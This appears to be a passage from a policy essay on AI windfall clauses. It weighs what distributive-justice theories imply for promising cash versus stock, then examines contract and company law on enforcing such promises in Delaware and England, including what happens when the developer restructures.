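A fund that pays the poorest first, or forbids people to sell their share, reflects a view of what people have a right to. Distributive justice is the branch of philosophy about who should have what, and why. Its leading theorists never had to choose between promising cash and promising stock, but their principles are precise enough for us to infer which form each would have reason to prefer.

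### Claims that someone agreed to

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *Distributive Justice*, holds that a distribution is just if everyone is entitled to what they have. People become entitled to a thing by acquiring it justly when nobody owned it, or by receiving it justly from someone who was entitled to it. A further principle covers the repair of past wrongs. On this view, whether a fortune is just depends on where each piece of it came from, not on its total size.

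Nozick's best-known example starts from whatever distribution the reader thinks fairest. A million basketball fans then each pay an extra 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain, who ends the season $250,000 richer. The fans were entitled to their money and chose to hand it over, so Nozick thinks the new distribution is also just. If a billion people freely paid an AI developer $20 a month, the same reasoning would justify its $240 billion a year in revenue.

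A windfall clause easily satisfies Nozick's theory. He complains that other theorists discuss who should receive things and forget that owners have a right to give them away. If a developer is entitled to its profits, it may promise some of them to a distributor, and a court that enforces the promise holds the developer to its own choice.

Nozick objects to a law that gives each citizen "an enforcible claim to some portion of the total social product". That total consists of things that particular people made, and the law would give everyone a claim on those things whether or not the makers had agreed. G. A. Cohen (1986), a critic of Nozick, summarizes the position as holding that any enforceable claim on another person's service must come from an agreement.

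For Nozick, whether a claim is just depends on how it was acquired, not on how many holdings it covers. A distributor that bought 1% of every company in the world from willing sellers would be entitled to those shares. But a tax payable in the stock of a single company would be unjust, even though the claim it created would be narrow.

Compensation for past wrongs is an exception, because a wrongdoer owes it without having promised it. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites. In claims like theirs, a particular company owes particular people for a particular act, and the debt doesn't grow if the company later earns a windfall. Nozick admits he knows of no thorough account of how far back such claims should reach.

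### Equal claims to the earth

Data centres use land, water and copper that nobody made. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick argues that people may take unowned things as long as this leaves no one worse off, so someone who takes the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes for the water. A researcher who invents a drug may set its price, because everyone else still has what they had before, and an AI developer is mostly in the same position.

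Left-libertarians agree that people own themselves, but they think everyone has an equal claim to natural resources. Thomas Paine argued in *Agrarian Justice* (1797) that the earth in its natural state was common property, so a farmer owns the improvements to a field but owes rent for the ground. He wanted a 10% tax on inheritances to pay everyone £15 at age 21 and £10 a year from age 50. Hillel Steiner proposes a global scheme in *An Essay on Rights* (1994), in which owners would pay the rental value of their natural resources, excluding improvements, into a fund in which every person has an equal share.

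Steiner's fund creates a proportional claim, but on the value of natural resources, which is much smaller than the value of the whole economy. Suppose a developer makes a profit of $2 trillion using land, water and minerals that would rent for $40 billion a year. It would owe $5 for each person alive. It would owe the same in a year with no profit, as would any other user of equally valuable resources. The fund would also capture the gains from AI pushing up land prices, which a stock fund misses.

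In *Libertarianism without Inequality* (2003), Michael Otsuka argues that natural resources should be divided so that everyone has the chance of an equally good life, which means people who are less able to earn need a larger share. In his island example, disabled people own the whole beach and able-bodied people own the farmland. The farmers trade food for time on the beach, and everyone can live well without a tax on anyone's work. If AI left most people unable to sell their labour, Otsuka's principle would seem to give them a large part of the land under the data centres and power stations, which developers would have to rent from them.

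Paine's second argument applies more directly to AI profits. He wrote that hardly anyone could build a fortune without society, so the owner owes part of it back. He didn't explain how to calculate the part that justice requires, and a windfall clause would need a number.

### The position of the worst off

John Rawls judges a society's main institutions as a whole. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he ranks equal basic liberties first, fair equality of opportunity second, and the difference principle third. The difference principle allows social and economic inequalities only if they are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged.

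Rawls's difference principle applies to laws and institutions, so it doesn't oblige a developer to sign anything. A legislature that followed it would choose whatever percentage most benefited the poor. If AI gains were $2 trillion a year under a 20% claim, the claim would raise $400 billion for the poor. If a 60% claim discouraged so much investment that the gains fell to $600 billion, it would raise only $360 billion. Rawls would choose the 20% claim, although it leaves the rich with far more.

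Beyond the distribution of income, Rawls also wants citizens to have roughly equal chances of influencing politics whatever their wealth. A company with profits of 2% of world output could buy a great deal of influence even after paying what it owed. As *A property-owning democracy* (2010) recounts, he concluded that the only economic systems that satisfied his principles were liberal socialism and property-owning democracy, in which private ownership of productive property is spread widely. He rejected welfare-state capitalism because it can support the poor while leaving a small class in control of the economy.

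For this reason Rawls's theory favors stock over cash, especially stock that many people own. It gives less support to a global clause, because Rawls meant the difference principle to apply within a single society. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999) he proposed only a limited duty to help very poor societies until they could maintain just institutions. A promise to all humanity fits better with the version defended by Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge, who have argued that the world economy is also a shared system, so the principle should cover everyone in it.

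### A guaranteed amount

Harry Frankfurt argues in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987) that distributions should be judged by whether each person has enough, not by how people's shares compare. If everyone had enough, it would not matter morally that some had more. He imagines ten people who each need five units of some resource to survive, when only forty units are available. If the units were divided equally, each person would get four and all ten would die, but giving five units each to eight people could save those eight.

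Frankfurt's view calls for promising each person a fixed sum, adjusted for prices, rather than a fraction of profits. A right to 1% of AI profits might bring someone too little this year and more than they need the next. The view also calls for giving the claim a high rank among creditors and keeping a reserve for bad years.

The sum needed depends on what counts as enough. The World Bank's poverty line is $3 a day, and roughly 800 million people live below it. Bringing them all up to that line would cost at most about $880 billion a year, and much less in practice because nearly all of them have some income. But Frankfurt's standard is higher than survival, since he thinks people have enough money when they are content with what they have or it would be reasonable for them to be. The amount this takes differs from person to person, so a contract would have to use a cruder standard.

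No single developer can guarantee a fixed sum in a year when it has no money. A diversified fund might be the best way to finance the payments, but beneficiaries would have a right to the payments, not to a share of the fund.

### Power over other people

Elizabeth Anderson's *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) argues that egalitarians should aim for a society in which people live as equals and nobody dominates anyone else, which philosophers call relational equality. Anderson would object to a few executives deciding who may use the most capable AI and for what, even if everyone had enough. Relational equality requires some material goods, since people need food, education and the means to take part in politics and working life, but it doesn't require equal wealth.

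Anderson's theory gives a reason to care about voting rights. The non-voting stock that O'Keefe and colleagues prefer would leave the executives' power intact. A wide claim would do little more to limit that power, because a distributor that spread the price of a 5% stake in OpenAI over all the world's companies would own too little of each to sway a stockholder vote. To influence a powerful company, the distributor needs a narrow claim with voting rights.

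A distributor with half the votes in every AI company could itself become a dominating power unless the beneficiaries could replace its managers. The Sovereign Automation Fund, in which members would hold a vote they could not sell, comes closer to what Anderson wants than a foundation run by experts.

Cash can also protect people from domination if they have a legal right to it. Someone who can sue for a payment doesn't have to please whoever pays it, and someone with a secure income can leave a bad employer. Payments that the developer could stop at will might have the opposite effect.

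### Equal starts and insured risks

Ronald Dworkin's theory gives the most detailed account of what an equal share is. In the second part of *What Is Equality?* (1981), he imagines shipwreck survivors on an uninhabited island. Each gets the same number of clamshells and uses them to bid for everything the island contains. An auctioneer adjusts the prices until everything sells and nobody wants to change a bid.

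The result passes what Dworkin calls the envy test, meaning that no one would prefer somebody else's bundle to their own. One person may end up with a vineyard and another with a fishing beach, but the bundles count as equal because anyone could have bought either one with their clamshells.

Dworkin rejects handing out identical bundles instead. If someone swapped the whole island for plovers' eggs and old claret and divided these equally, nobody would envy anyone, but the choice of goods would be unfair to a person who hated both. Identical fractions of every AI company are open to a milder version of the same objection, because a farmer might prefer computing capacity and a dying patient might prefer cash. Dworkin's theory therefore points towards claims of equal value that people can trade, and a ban on sales would need a special defence. One good defence is that buyers know far more than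 sellers, as they did when Russia handed out its vouchers.

After the auction, luck begins to make people unequal. Dworkin distinguishes option luck, the result of a gamble someone chose, from brute luck, the result of a risk no one chose. Losing money on a lottery ticket is bad option luck, and being hit by a meteorite is bad brute luck. Lecture notes for Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being* (2023) explain that insurance connects the two, because when people can insure against a loss, going without insurance becomes a gamble they chose.

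Few people can buy insurance against AI making their skills worthless. For such cases, Dworkin asks what insurance people would have bought if they all had equal money and faced the same odds. Suppose everyone had a 15% chance of losing a wage of $40,000, and most would have insured half of it. A fair premium would be $3,000 a year. A government could collect roughly that amount through taxes and pay $20,000 to each person who lost their wage.

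This is an argument for paying displaced workers, not for paying everyone equally. O'Keefe and colleagues justify their clause similarly, comparing it to "unemployability insurance". But if AI displaced nearly all workers, too few would be left to pay the premiums. Most of the money would have to come from the owners of AI, and the distributor would need a claim on those owners.

### Equal holdings and equal fractions

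A small example shows most clearly how the theories differ. Four people each receive stock worth $100,000. Ana's is all in Company A, Ben's is all in Company B, and Carla and Dev each split theirs equally between the two. Company A then triples in value and Company B fails.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ana (Company A) | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Ben (Company B) | $100,000 | nothing |
| Carla (half in each) | $100,000 | $150,000 |
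| Dev (half in each) | $100,000 | $150,000 |

Each pair started with $200,000 and finished with $300,000. Carla and Dev are still equal. Is there anything wrong with the gap between Ana and Ben?

For Dworkin, this depends on how they got their stock. If the distributor assigned the companies by lot and banned trading, Ben's loss is brute luck, and he should get whatever people in his position would have insured themselves for. If Ana and Ben each had $100,000 to invest and picked their own companies, Ben took a risk he could have avoided by doing what Carla did, so he has no claim on Ana. In an example from Pomona College's notes, two gamblers play the same game and leave with very different piles of chips. They are still equal in Dworkin's sense, because they had the same resources and took the same gamble.

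In a third version, the distributor assigns the stock but lets people swap it at market prices. If Ben understood this and could easily have exchanged half his stock for stock in Company A, his loss looks more like option luck. A right to swap would then achieve much of what equal fractions would. However, many beneficiaries would not know that they ought to use it, so it would be hard to say they chose to risk their losses.

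Nozick would see no injustice in any version, as long as the stock came from someone entitled to give it. If the distributor had promised to treat everyone alike, Ben might have a complaint against it, but the complaint would be about the broken promise. Steiner's principle is also satisfied once people have received equal value. Otsuka's principle is not, at least if Ben had no choice, because Ben no longer has an equal chance of a good life.

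Rawls's theory applies to rules, not to Ana and Ben as individuals. But a rule that put half the population in Ben's position would leave the worst off with nothing, while a rule that gave everyone half of each company would leave them with $150,000.

Frankfurt's answer depends on how much money is enough to live on for the relevant period. If $120,000 is enough, equal fractions give both Carla and Dev enough, while separate holdings give only Ana enough. If it takes $200,000, Ana still has enough, but Carla and Dev both fall short. Like the ten people with forty units between them, Carla and Dev might do better with unequal shares.

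Anderson would ask whether Ben can still live as Ana's equal. She would help him even if he had known the risk when he chose Company B. She objects that theories based on luck abandon people to the results of their own bad choices, even allowing an ambulance crew to leave an uninsured driver at the roadside. A distributor that adopted her view would guarantee Ben a minimum whatever he had chosen, and might then let him gamble with the rest.

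Equal fractions protect Carla and Dev only from having different luck. If both companies had failed, they would have been equally poor.

### Spreading ownership early or paying people later

Redistribution takes from some people and gives to others. *The Predistribution Solution* (Vogel and Malhotra, 2025) contrasts it with predistribution, which aims to make opportunities, resources and power more equal through measures such as public investment in education. The political scientist Jacob Hacker popularized the term in 2011, but the economist James Meade had already made much of the argument by 1964, in his work on automation.

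In *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property*, Meade feared that automated industries would need few workers, so wages would fall, a few owners would become immensely rich, and many others would become their servants. Taxing the owners heavily every year might weaken their incentive to work and invest. Meade preferred to spread property itself, partly through taxes on large gifts and inheritances that would encourage the rich to divide their wealth among many heirs. In *Agathotopia* (1989) he added that the state should own about half the country's capital, leave private managers in charge of it, and pay the income to all citizens as a social dividend.

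Rawls borrowed the idea of property-owning democracy from Meade. In a passage that HuffPost quotes, he proposes spreading assets and skills at the start of each period instead of moving income to the poor at the end.

One problem is that poor people may sell their assets to rich people. In *A Future for Socialism* (1994), the economist John Roemer proposed giving every adult an equal number of coupons that could buy only stock. People could move their coupons between funds that held stock in different companies and would collect dividends in cash, but they could not sell the coupons for money. The coupons would return to the state when their holder died. The scheme resembles Dworkin's auction, except that people could not turn their holdings into cash. Ben could swap half his holding, but he could not sell it in a bad month.

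Roemer also expected widespread ownership to change what companies do. Suppose a developer could raise its profits by $1 billion by dropping a safety measure, at a cost of $10 to each of 300 million people. An owner of 1% of the company would gain $10 million and lose $10. If all 300 million people owned equal shares, each would gain $3.33 and lose $10, so they would want to keep the safety measure. This works only if the owners have votes and the harm falls on them rather than on foreigners.

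Saffron Huang and Sam Manning's *Predistribution over Redistribution*, published by the Collective Intelligence Project in August 2024, uses these ideas to argue against the windfall clause. Their main objection is that the clause pays only after one company has become extraordinarily rich, when it may be powerful enough to overturn, evade or ignore its promise. The payments would also not change whatever was making the company so rich. Huang and Manning would rather act early, for example by sharing computing capacity between countries, extending internet access and supporting tools that make workers more capable instead of replacing them.

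Critics understate what the clause would require when they write that a company with profits of 10% of world output would donate about 1.81% of those profits. Under the 2020 brackets, it would owe 1.81% of world output, which is about 18% of its profits. It would still keep more than four-fifths of its profits, so their worry about the company's power still applies.

Huang and Manning also argue that governments would probably split, regulate or nationalise an AI company before it owed a windfall. The American government broke up the Bell System, the country's telephone monopoly, though its revenue was less than 2% of American output at its peak in the 1970s, and the British Crown took over the East India Company. This argument conflicts with their earlier one, because a government that can break up a company can also make it pay, though either argument would count against the clause if it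 were right.

Huang and Manning argue in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* that governments listen to citizens partly because they need their taxes. If AI companies produced most of the wealth and the state mainly handed it out, people would depend on the state and have little to bargain with. A basic income could avoid this if it started early enough for people to invest in skills and technology, but Huang and Manning doubt that voters would support one before jobs disappeared.

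Huang and Manning's main American precedent for predistribution is the GI Bill of 1944, which gave veterans education, home loans and business loans. It helped build a large middle class, but local banks and officials often shut Black veterans out. A 1947 survey of thirteen Mississippi cities found that Black veterans had received 2 of 3,229 government-guaranteed loans. Because assets received early can keep growing for generations, the effects of an unfair start can too. Huang and Manning also praise Norway, which taxes oil profits at 78%. This tax falls on gains that have already arrived, so it's a better precedent for a windfall clause than for predistribution.

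One argument for later payment is that nobody knows which jobs AI will eliminate. A distributor that spends its money on training today may teach skills that are useless in five years, and any computers it hands out will be outdated by then. If it waits, it can pay the people who actually lost out. A late payment can also be much larger than an early one, because developers are more willing to promise money they will probably never owe.

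In a rough calculation, a developer with profits of $2 trillion would pay $209 billion a year under a clause with the 2020 brackets, while 5% of its stock would carry a claim on $100 billion. If the stock is certain to pay, the clause has the higher expected payout only when the developer is more than 48% likely to honour it. The real threshold is lower, because a government can seize stock and a board can withhold dividends. Someone who shares Huang and Manning's fears about power should still want the stock.

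The choice is less stark than it seems, because the parties to a windfall clause agree on the right to payment early and only the payment comes late. O'Keefe and colleagues see this as an advantage because people bargain more sensibly in calm circumstances than after some have become very rich and others resent it. A promise made years ahead also gives its expected beneficiaries time to organize to defend it. A clause that gave the distributor some stock at signing and promised cash later would give it a stake in the developer before the developer became powerful, at a cost the developer's directors might still accept.

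### Where the choice depends on the theory

None of these philosophers has a reason to condemn a developer for giving away part of its windfall, provided the gift doesn't give it power over the recipients. None of them gives every person a basic right to an equal fraction of all the world's wealth, either. Steiner comes closest, but the total he would divide includes only what nature provides. The others would support a claim on the whole economy as a means to another end, such as a higher minimum income or protection against brute luck. If a narrower claim served that end better, they would have no principled reason to keep the broader one.

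If Nozick is right, the distributor may receive only what owners promise, sell or owe as compensation, and the compulsory American proposals are unjust whatever they fund. The other theories allow some compulsion, though left-libertarians would apply it to land and other natural resources. If Frankfurt is right, the clause should set a sum per person and let the developer keep whatever is left after paying it. Under Rawls's theory, the developer may owe more even after everyone has enough, because the worst off could still gain.

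Dworkin's theory gives people a reason to want claims they can trade, while Roemer would stop them from cashing out. A distributor can satisfy both to some extent by letting people swap holdings but not sell them for cash. There is no similar compromise between broad holdings and voting power, because the same money can buy either a noticeable voice in one developer or a tiny part of every company in the world. People who fear domination will prefer the voice in one developer, while people who fear bad luck will prefer the broad holding.

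## Whether a court would enforce the promise

None of these choices matters if the developer can refuse to pay without consequence. Contract law determines whether the promise is binding and what the distributor gets if the developer breaks it. The parties can choose which country's contract law applies. Company law determines whether directors may make the promise and issue the stock, and which country's company law applies depends on where the developer is registered.

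### Why the promise binds in the United States

American courts do not normally enforce a promise to make a gift. They look for consideration, something the other side gives in return. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the distributor could agree to publicise the developer's generosity and set up charitable programmes, which would make the clause an ordinary contract.

If the distributor gave nothing in return, it could rely on promissory estoppel, a rule that makes a promise binding when someone has reasonably acted on it and would suffer injustice if it were broken. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American law, does not require charities to prove that they acted on a pledge. In one of its examples, a donor promises a university $100,000 in five instalments and dies after paying two, and the estate owes the rest. California and New York require the charity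 to have acted on the pledge, but O'Keefe and colleagues think that setting up a distributor would be enough.

This fallback may not secure the full sum, because the Restatement also lets a court limit the remedy "as justice requires". If the distributor had spent $5 million on offices and staff, a judge might decide that justice requires an award of only $5 million instead of $488 billion. Giving the developer something real in return for the promise is an easy way to guard against that.

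### Could stockholders stop the payments?

Under Delaware's business judgment rule, courts leave business decisions to directors who inform themselves, act in good faith and have no personal interest in the outcome. Gifts must also be reasonable in size, and the courts use the 10% limit on tax deductions for charitable gifts as a guide. In the only Delaware case on that guide, the parties disagreed over whether a gift to a museum was 7% or more than 15% of the company's income. The court upheld the gift without deciding which figure was right.

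A windfall payment could easily exceed 10% of income. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the clause by its expected cost on the day the directors signed it. They compare the clause to the stock options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company had recently been worth about $100 million. The options eventually brought in more than $5.3 billion, but that doesn't make them excessive pay when they were granted. The comparison is imperfect because options give an executive a reason to make the company more valuable, and a windfall clause does not.

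In January 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled stock options that Tesla had granted Elon Musk, potentially worth $56 billion, after finding that Musk effectively controlled the company and that stockholders had approved the grant on defective information. The state supreme court restored the options in December 2025, when they were worth up to $139 billion. *A Theory of Corporate Remedies* (Bratton and Sepe, 2026) recounts that the justices could not agree on the substance and held only that cancellation was the wrong remedy. So the case doesn't establish that a grant is fair because it looked cheap when it was made. A developer whose founder controls the company, and might help choose the charities, should have independent directors approve the clause.

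Directors' decisions are harder to challenge in England. According to *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a 2022 study by John Bridge, then a law student, an English court will overrule directors only if they acted in bad faith or made a decision that no reasonable director could have made.

Stockholders who object also have limited time to sue, generally three years in Delaware from when the directors sign the contract. In one case that O'Keefe and colleagues cite, a company had agreed in 1986 to charter seven ships for ten years, and a stockholder sued in 1990. The court held that later payments under the contract were not new wrongs, so they did not restart the three years. The period can start later if directors conceal what they have done, so a developer should announce the clause when it signs.

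A stockholder who missed the deadline might still ask a court to block the payments. O'Keefe and colleagues think the request would fail, because courts are very reluctant to take away the contract rights of an innocent third party. That protection would be weaker for a distributor run by the directors' friends.

### Damages for a windfall that has not arrived

Bridge was less worried about whether the promise binds than about what the distributor would get if the developer broke it. The usual remedy is damages, which is money meant to put the distributor where it would have been if the developer had kept its promise. English courts normally value the loss at the date of the breach. If the loss depends on future events, they multiply it by the chance of those events, but they award nothing for a chance that is only "remote speculation".

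Suppose a developer abandons its promise two years before a windfall that would have required it to pay the distributor $488 billion. If the true chance of the windfall at that date is 20%, fair damages are $97.6 billion, ignoring the two-year delay. A judge who put the chance at 1% would award $4.88 billion, and one who considered the windfall too speculative would award nothing. The distributor would have to prove its case mainly from technical records that the developer controls.

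A judge would find it harder to dismiss a windfall as fantasy now than in 2022, given what investors are willing to pay for AI companies. But a developer's lawyers could still portray annual profits of more than a trillion dollars as absurd.

The rule about the date of breach also has exceptions. In the *Golden Victory* case (2007), a company had broken a contract to hire a ship in 2001. Britain's highest court reduced the damages because the contract would have let the company cancel when the Iraq war began in 2003. If courts can use later events to lower damages, a distributor could argue that they should also consider a windfall that arrives before the trial.

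More importantly, the objection applies mainly to breaches before the windfall. Once the developer has earned the profits, its accounts and the windfall function determine the amount due. The distributor can then sue for that amount as a debt, without predicting anything or proving a loss. Bridge accepts that courts would have little trouble enforcing payments already overdue.

The other main remedy is specific performance, a court order to keep the promise instead of paying damages. Courts seldom grant it for a promise of money, because damages are money too, but they make exceptions. In *Beswick v Beswick* (1967), a man took over his uncle's coal business and promised to pay the uncle's widow £5 a week. The uncle's estate lost almost nothing when he stopped paying, so damages would have been trivial, and the court ordered him to keep paying her. A distributor that collects money for other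 people could similarly argue that damages would be inadequate because its own loss is small.

English courts also refuse specific performance if the person seeking it gave nothing for the promise, or if the order would make the developer break a contract with an outsider who acted in good faith, such as a buyer of its technology. The first problem is easy to avoid because what is given in return, called consideration, can be very small. *England & Wales & Windfalls* notes that an English court once accepted three chocolate wrappers. A deed, a formal document that binds without consideration, is a useful backup but would not by itself entitle anyone to specific performance. Reliance on the promise cannot replace consideration either, because promissory estoppel in England works only as a defence.

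### When breaking the promise is cheaper

Lawyers call it an efficient breach when a party saves money by breaking a contract and paying whatever the court orders. Let *D* be the amount the developer owes, *L* its legal costs and *p* the chance that a court makes it pay. Keeping the promise costs *D*, and breaking it costs *pD* + *L* on average. Breach is therefore cheaper when

*pD* + *L* < *D*, or equivalently *p* < 1 − *L*/*D*.

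If the developer owes $488 billion and would spend $1 billion on lawyers, breaching the promise costs less on average than keeping it whenever *p*, the probability that a court enforces the promise, is below about 99.8%. At 80%, breaching saves $96.6 billion on average. Making the loser pay both sides' legal fees would barely change these figures.

The calculation is incomplete, because it also implies that a shop that owes a supplier $10,000 and would spend $500 on a lawyer should refuse to pay whenever *p* is below 95%. Most shops pay, partly because they would otherwise lose the supplier. Bridge acknowledges leaving out goodwill, employees' loyalty and political risk. A developer that openly cheated a charity meant to benefit all humanity would give governments a strong excuse to tax or seize its profits. To outweigh the saving at *p* = 80%, such costs would have to reach $96.6 billion,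 which is possible for a company earning trillions. At 20%, they would have to reach about $389 billion.

So much depends on *p*. It should be high when the developer withholds an overdue payment, and much lower when it breaks the promise early and the parties disagree about what the distributor has lost. It also depends on whether courts can still control such a powerful company. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that the developer might bribe or threaten officials. They suggest choosing courts with broad jurisdiction and giving the distributor any AI that would help the developer in the lawsuit.

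The clause could also make a developer that loses in court pay a surcharge. If the developer then owed 1.25 times the original debt, breach would no longer save it money on average at *p* = 80%. But English courts strike out a penalty that is out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest, and American courts will not enforce agreed damages that are unreasonably large. A court might enforce a modest surcharge, but the lower *p* is, the larger the surcharge has to be to offset the gain from breach.

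### Why stock is easier to enforce

Bridge recommends promising stock because courts more readily order someone to hand over a thing that money can't replace. English courts treat land, unusual goods and stock in private companies this way. A distributor denied 5% of a private developer cannot buy the same holding elsewhere. If the developer's stock trades on an exchange, the distributor could buy some with its damages, so the clause should promise a special class of stock that isn't for sale.

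A judge who orders the developer to deliver stock also doesn't have to value it. Bratton and Sepe, whose main subject is lawsuits against directors, argue that specific remedies work better than damages when the facts behind a valuation are hard to establish in court. An AI company would be very hard to value shortly before a possible windfall. The court would still have to decide whether the developer had reached the threshold, unless the promise was to hand over an option or convertible bond at signing.

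Company law creates further obstacles. English law gives existing stockholders the first right to buy new stock. According to *England & Wales & Windfalls*, the default rules require a majority vote to approve the new issue and a 75% vote to set aside the first right. Creating a new class of stock usually requires another 75% vote to amend the articles of association (the company's constitution). Holders of just over a quarter of the votes could therefore block the plan. A company can adopt different rules, most easily when its founders still own most of the stock.

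These votes would be a formality at Google DeepMind, the leading English developer, because Alphabet owns all of it. At a company with many investors, directors who promised stock before seeking approval might be unable to deliver it, and the distributor would have to claim damages instead. The company should hold the votes before it signs and grant the distributor an option or convertible bond at once. English law requires approval when a company grants a right to new stock, but not again when the holder uses that right. In Delaware, stockholders have no first right to new stock unless the charter gives them one, but the charter must authorise enough stock to cover the promise.

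### Delaware's broken mergers

Delaware courts are more willing than English courts to order specific performance, at least in mergers. In April 2022 Elon Musk agreed to buy Twitter for about $44 billion, but by July he was trying to get out of the deal. Twitter asked a Delaware court to order him to complete it. He completed the purchase in October, before the judge had ruled, and later told the BBC that he did so because she was about to force him.

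Contract textbooks still describe specific performance as an exceptional remedy for cases where damages are inadequate. *Foreword* (Jackson and Rock, 2023) reports that it has become the presumptive remedy in merger cases. Delaware judges reason that if experienced companies with good lawyers have agreed on a remedy, a court should respect their agreement. Jackson and Rock ask why this reasoning should not apply to other contracts between sophisticated parties. English courts, by contrast, resist any term that would dictate whether they order specific performance.

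A windfall clause may qualify for the Delaware approach if a well-advised distributor negotiates it and gives something worthwhile in return. The case for applying the approach to a pure gift is much weaker, because the distributor did not bargain for the remedy and promissory estoppel lets the judge decide how far the remedy goes. Applying it even to a negotiated clause would be new, and the trend has critics. Aggarwal, Choi and Min (2025) argue in *Merger Remedies Unbound* that Delaware courts should return to the older rule and order specific performance only when damages are inadequate.

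The Twitter deal also produced a ruling that a developer might try to use. One term of the agreement would have let Twitter recover the $12 billion its stockholders stood to gain from the sale if Musk broke the agreement. In *Crispo v. Musk* (2023), the court held the term unenforceable as a penalty, partly because the stockholders, not Twitter, would have suffered the loss. A developer could likewise argue that a distributor that only passes money on has lost nothing. The distributor could reply that Musk had promised to pay the stockholders, while the developer promised to pay the distributor itself, and the contract should state this clearly.

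Delaware's legislature overrode the ruling in 2024, and merger agreements may now include penalties for breach. Aggarwal and colleagues worry that the new law goes too far. It doesn't help a distributor, because it covers only mergers and similar combinations.

### Can better drafting help?

Bridge suggests, among other options, that a panel of experts, chosen in advance, decide how much an early breach has cost the distributor. Courts rarely overturn such decisions. But the developer would push for experts who doubt that a large windfall is likely, and nobody can tell today whose forecasts will be good in 20 years. The developer will also know more than the panel. If it privately put the chance of a $488 billion payment at 50% and expected the panel to say 10%, it could breach early and pay $48.8 billion to escape an obligation it valued at $244 billion.

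Alternatively, both sides could declare in the contract that a windfall is not remote speculation, which might stop the developer from saying otherwise in court. Bridge suspects that an English judge would treat this as a disguised penalty. Even if the declaration survived, the judge would still have to estimate the chance of a windfall and could choose a tiny one. Bridge's sample wording, which calls it "realistic and reasonable" to expect a windfall, could also undermine the directors' best defence for signing, which is that a windfall is very unlikely. A safer version would say that the chance is small but real and deserves compensation.

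A duty of good faith would forbid the developer from following the clause's wording while defeating its purpose. American law reads such a duty into contracts generally. English courts rarely do, and they often read even an explicit one narrowly. In 2013 the Court of Appeal limited a good-faith clause in a hospital catering contract to two specific matters, though the clause looked general. Some judges have read such clauses more broadly. In a 2007 case described in *England & Wales & Windfalls*, the High Court relied on a good-faith clause to stop an early sale of property that would have deprived the other party of its commission.

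The study recommends opening the contract with a statement of its purpose and adding both general and specific duties of good faith. To enforce those duties, the distributor would still have to prove what the developer's managers intended, and the duties would not cover a developer that gives away valuable technology by mistake. Outright prohibitions are therefore better where the parties can foresee the problem. For example, the contract could forbid the developer from transferring AI patents or software to another company in exchange for stock without a day's notice. The distributor could then ask a court to stop the transfer, which is much easier than reversing it.

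Competition law poses a smaller risk. If several developers publicly urged one another to sign, the British regulator might conclude that they were coordinating to weaken competition, for instance by agreeing to leave themselves less money for research. The clauses would then be void, and a developer might accept a fine of up to 10% of its turnover to escape them. Bridge thinks this unlikely. Still, promises that take effect only once most rivals have joined would attract more suspicion than separate ones, so the companies should consult regulators first. Publicity is also a poor choice of consideration in England, because the regulator might see it as a signal to rivals.

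### Ranking the claims

The ranking below runs from easiest to hardest to enforce. It assumes the distributor has given consideration and the developer is solvent. It leaves out stock or property the developer has already handed over, since the distributor would own that and wouldn't need a court to order delivery.

| Promise | If the developer breaks it early | Once the distributor is due something |
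|---|---|---|
| A named piece of land or an existing patent | An order to transfer it is likely | The same |
| Stock | An order to issue a promised option or bond is possible | An order to deliver is likely for private or special stock, if the company has the necessary approvals |
| A percentage of revenue | Damages based partly on past sales | A judgment for the sum |
| Cash from windfall profits | Damages, which may be nothing | A judgment for the sum |

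A promise of revenue is easier to enforce than a promise of windfall cash because a judge can use the company's past sales to estimate what is owed, and because the parties have fewer costs to argue about. The difference is small once a payment is overdue.

Computing capacity does not belong in the top row, although it comes from physical machines. Courts are reluctant to make orders they would have to supervise for years. In 1997 Britain's highest court refused to order a supermarket to stay open for the rest of its lease, and running data centres for a distributor would be harder to supervise than running a shop. The distributor would probably get damages instead, based on the market price of similar capacity.

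## What happens to each claim when the company is sold, merged, split or insolvent

Winning in court does the distributor little good if the developer no longer owns the business that earns the windfall. Decades may pass after the signing, and in that time the developer might sell its best technology, merge with a rival, split in two or go bankrupt. Most such changes are legal, and managers often have good reasons for them unrelated to the clause.

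The table shows the usual result when the promise has no special terms for the event. The last column covers rights that the distributor already owns and has publicly registered, such as part of a patent.

| Event | Promise of cash | Stock | Revenue share | Registered right in an asset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profits move to an affiliate | May escape the clause | Safe if it is stock in the parent | Falls if the affiliate makes the sales | Continues |
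| Sale of the key technology | Little or nothing if the sale comes early | A share of the price | Ends for that technology | Continues under the new owner |
| Merger | Binds the developer, but often not its buyer | Becomes the buyer's stock, or cash | Binds the developer, but often not its buyer | Continues |
| Spin-off of the AI business | Stays with the old company, which now earns less | Stock in both companies | Stays with the old company | Continues |
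| New legal form | Continues | Becomes a stake in the new entity | Continues | Continues |
| Insolvency | Part of any overdue sum | Usually nothing | Part of any overdue sum | Usually continues |
| Nationalisation | Depends on the government | Compensation, perhaps | Depends on the government | Compensation, perhaps |

### Profits moved to an affiliate

A developer could move profits to an affiliate that never signed the clause, such as a parent, subsidiary or other company under the same control. O'Keefe and colleagues compare this to a corporate inversion, in which an American company places itself under a foreign parent to save tax. Their remedy is to bind the whole group. Accounting rules support this, because a parent's income statement must include the profits of every company it majority-owns.

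A developer could get around the accounting rule by keeping 40% of a new company and giving the other 60% to its own stockholders. The same people would own both companies, but the developer's accounts would normally include only 40% of the new company's profits. The clause should therefore also cover companies with mostly the same owners as the developer.

Courts can disregard an obvious sham. In *Jones v Lipman* (1962), a man agreed to sell his house, changed his mind and transferred it to a company he controlled. An English judge ordered him and the company to complete the sale. An affiliate with its own staff and customers would be harder to dismiss as a sham.

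Stock in the parent gives a claim on whatever its subsidiaries earn. Stock in a subsidiary is riskier, since the parent can take the profits by overcharging it for computing capacity. A revenue share is similarly vulnerable because the developer can license its model cheaply to an affiliate that resells it at full price. The contract should therefore count sales to outside customers.

### Selling the technology after it succeeds

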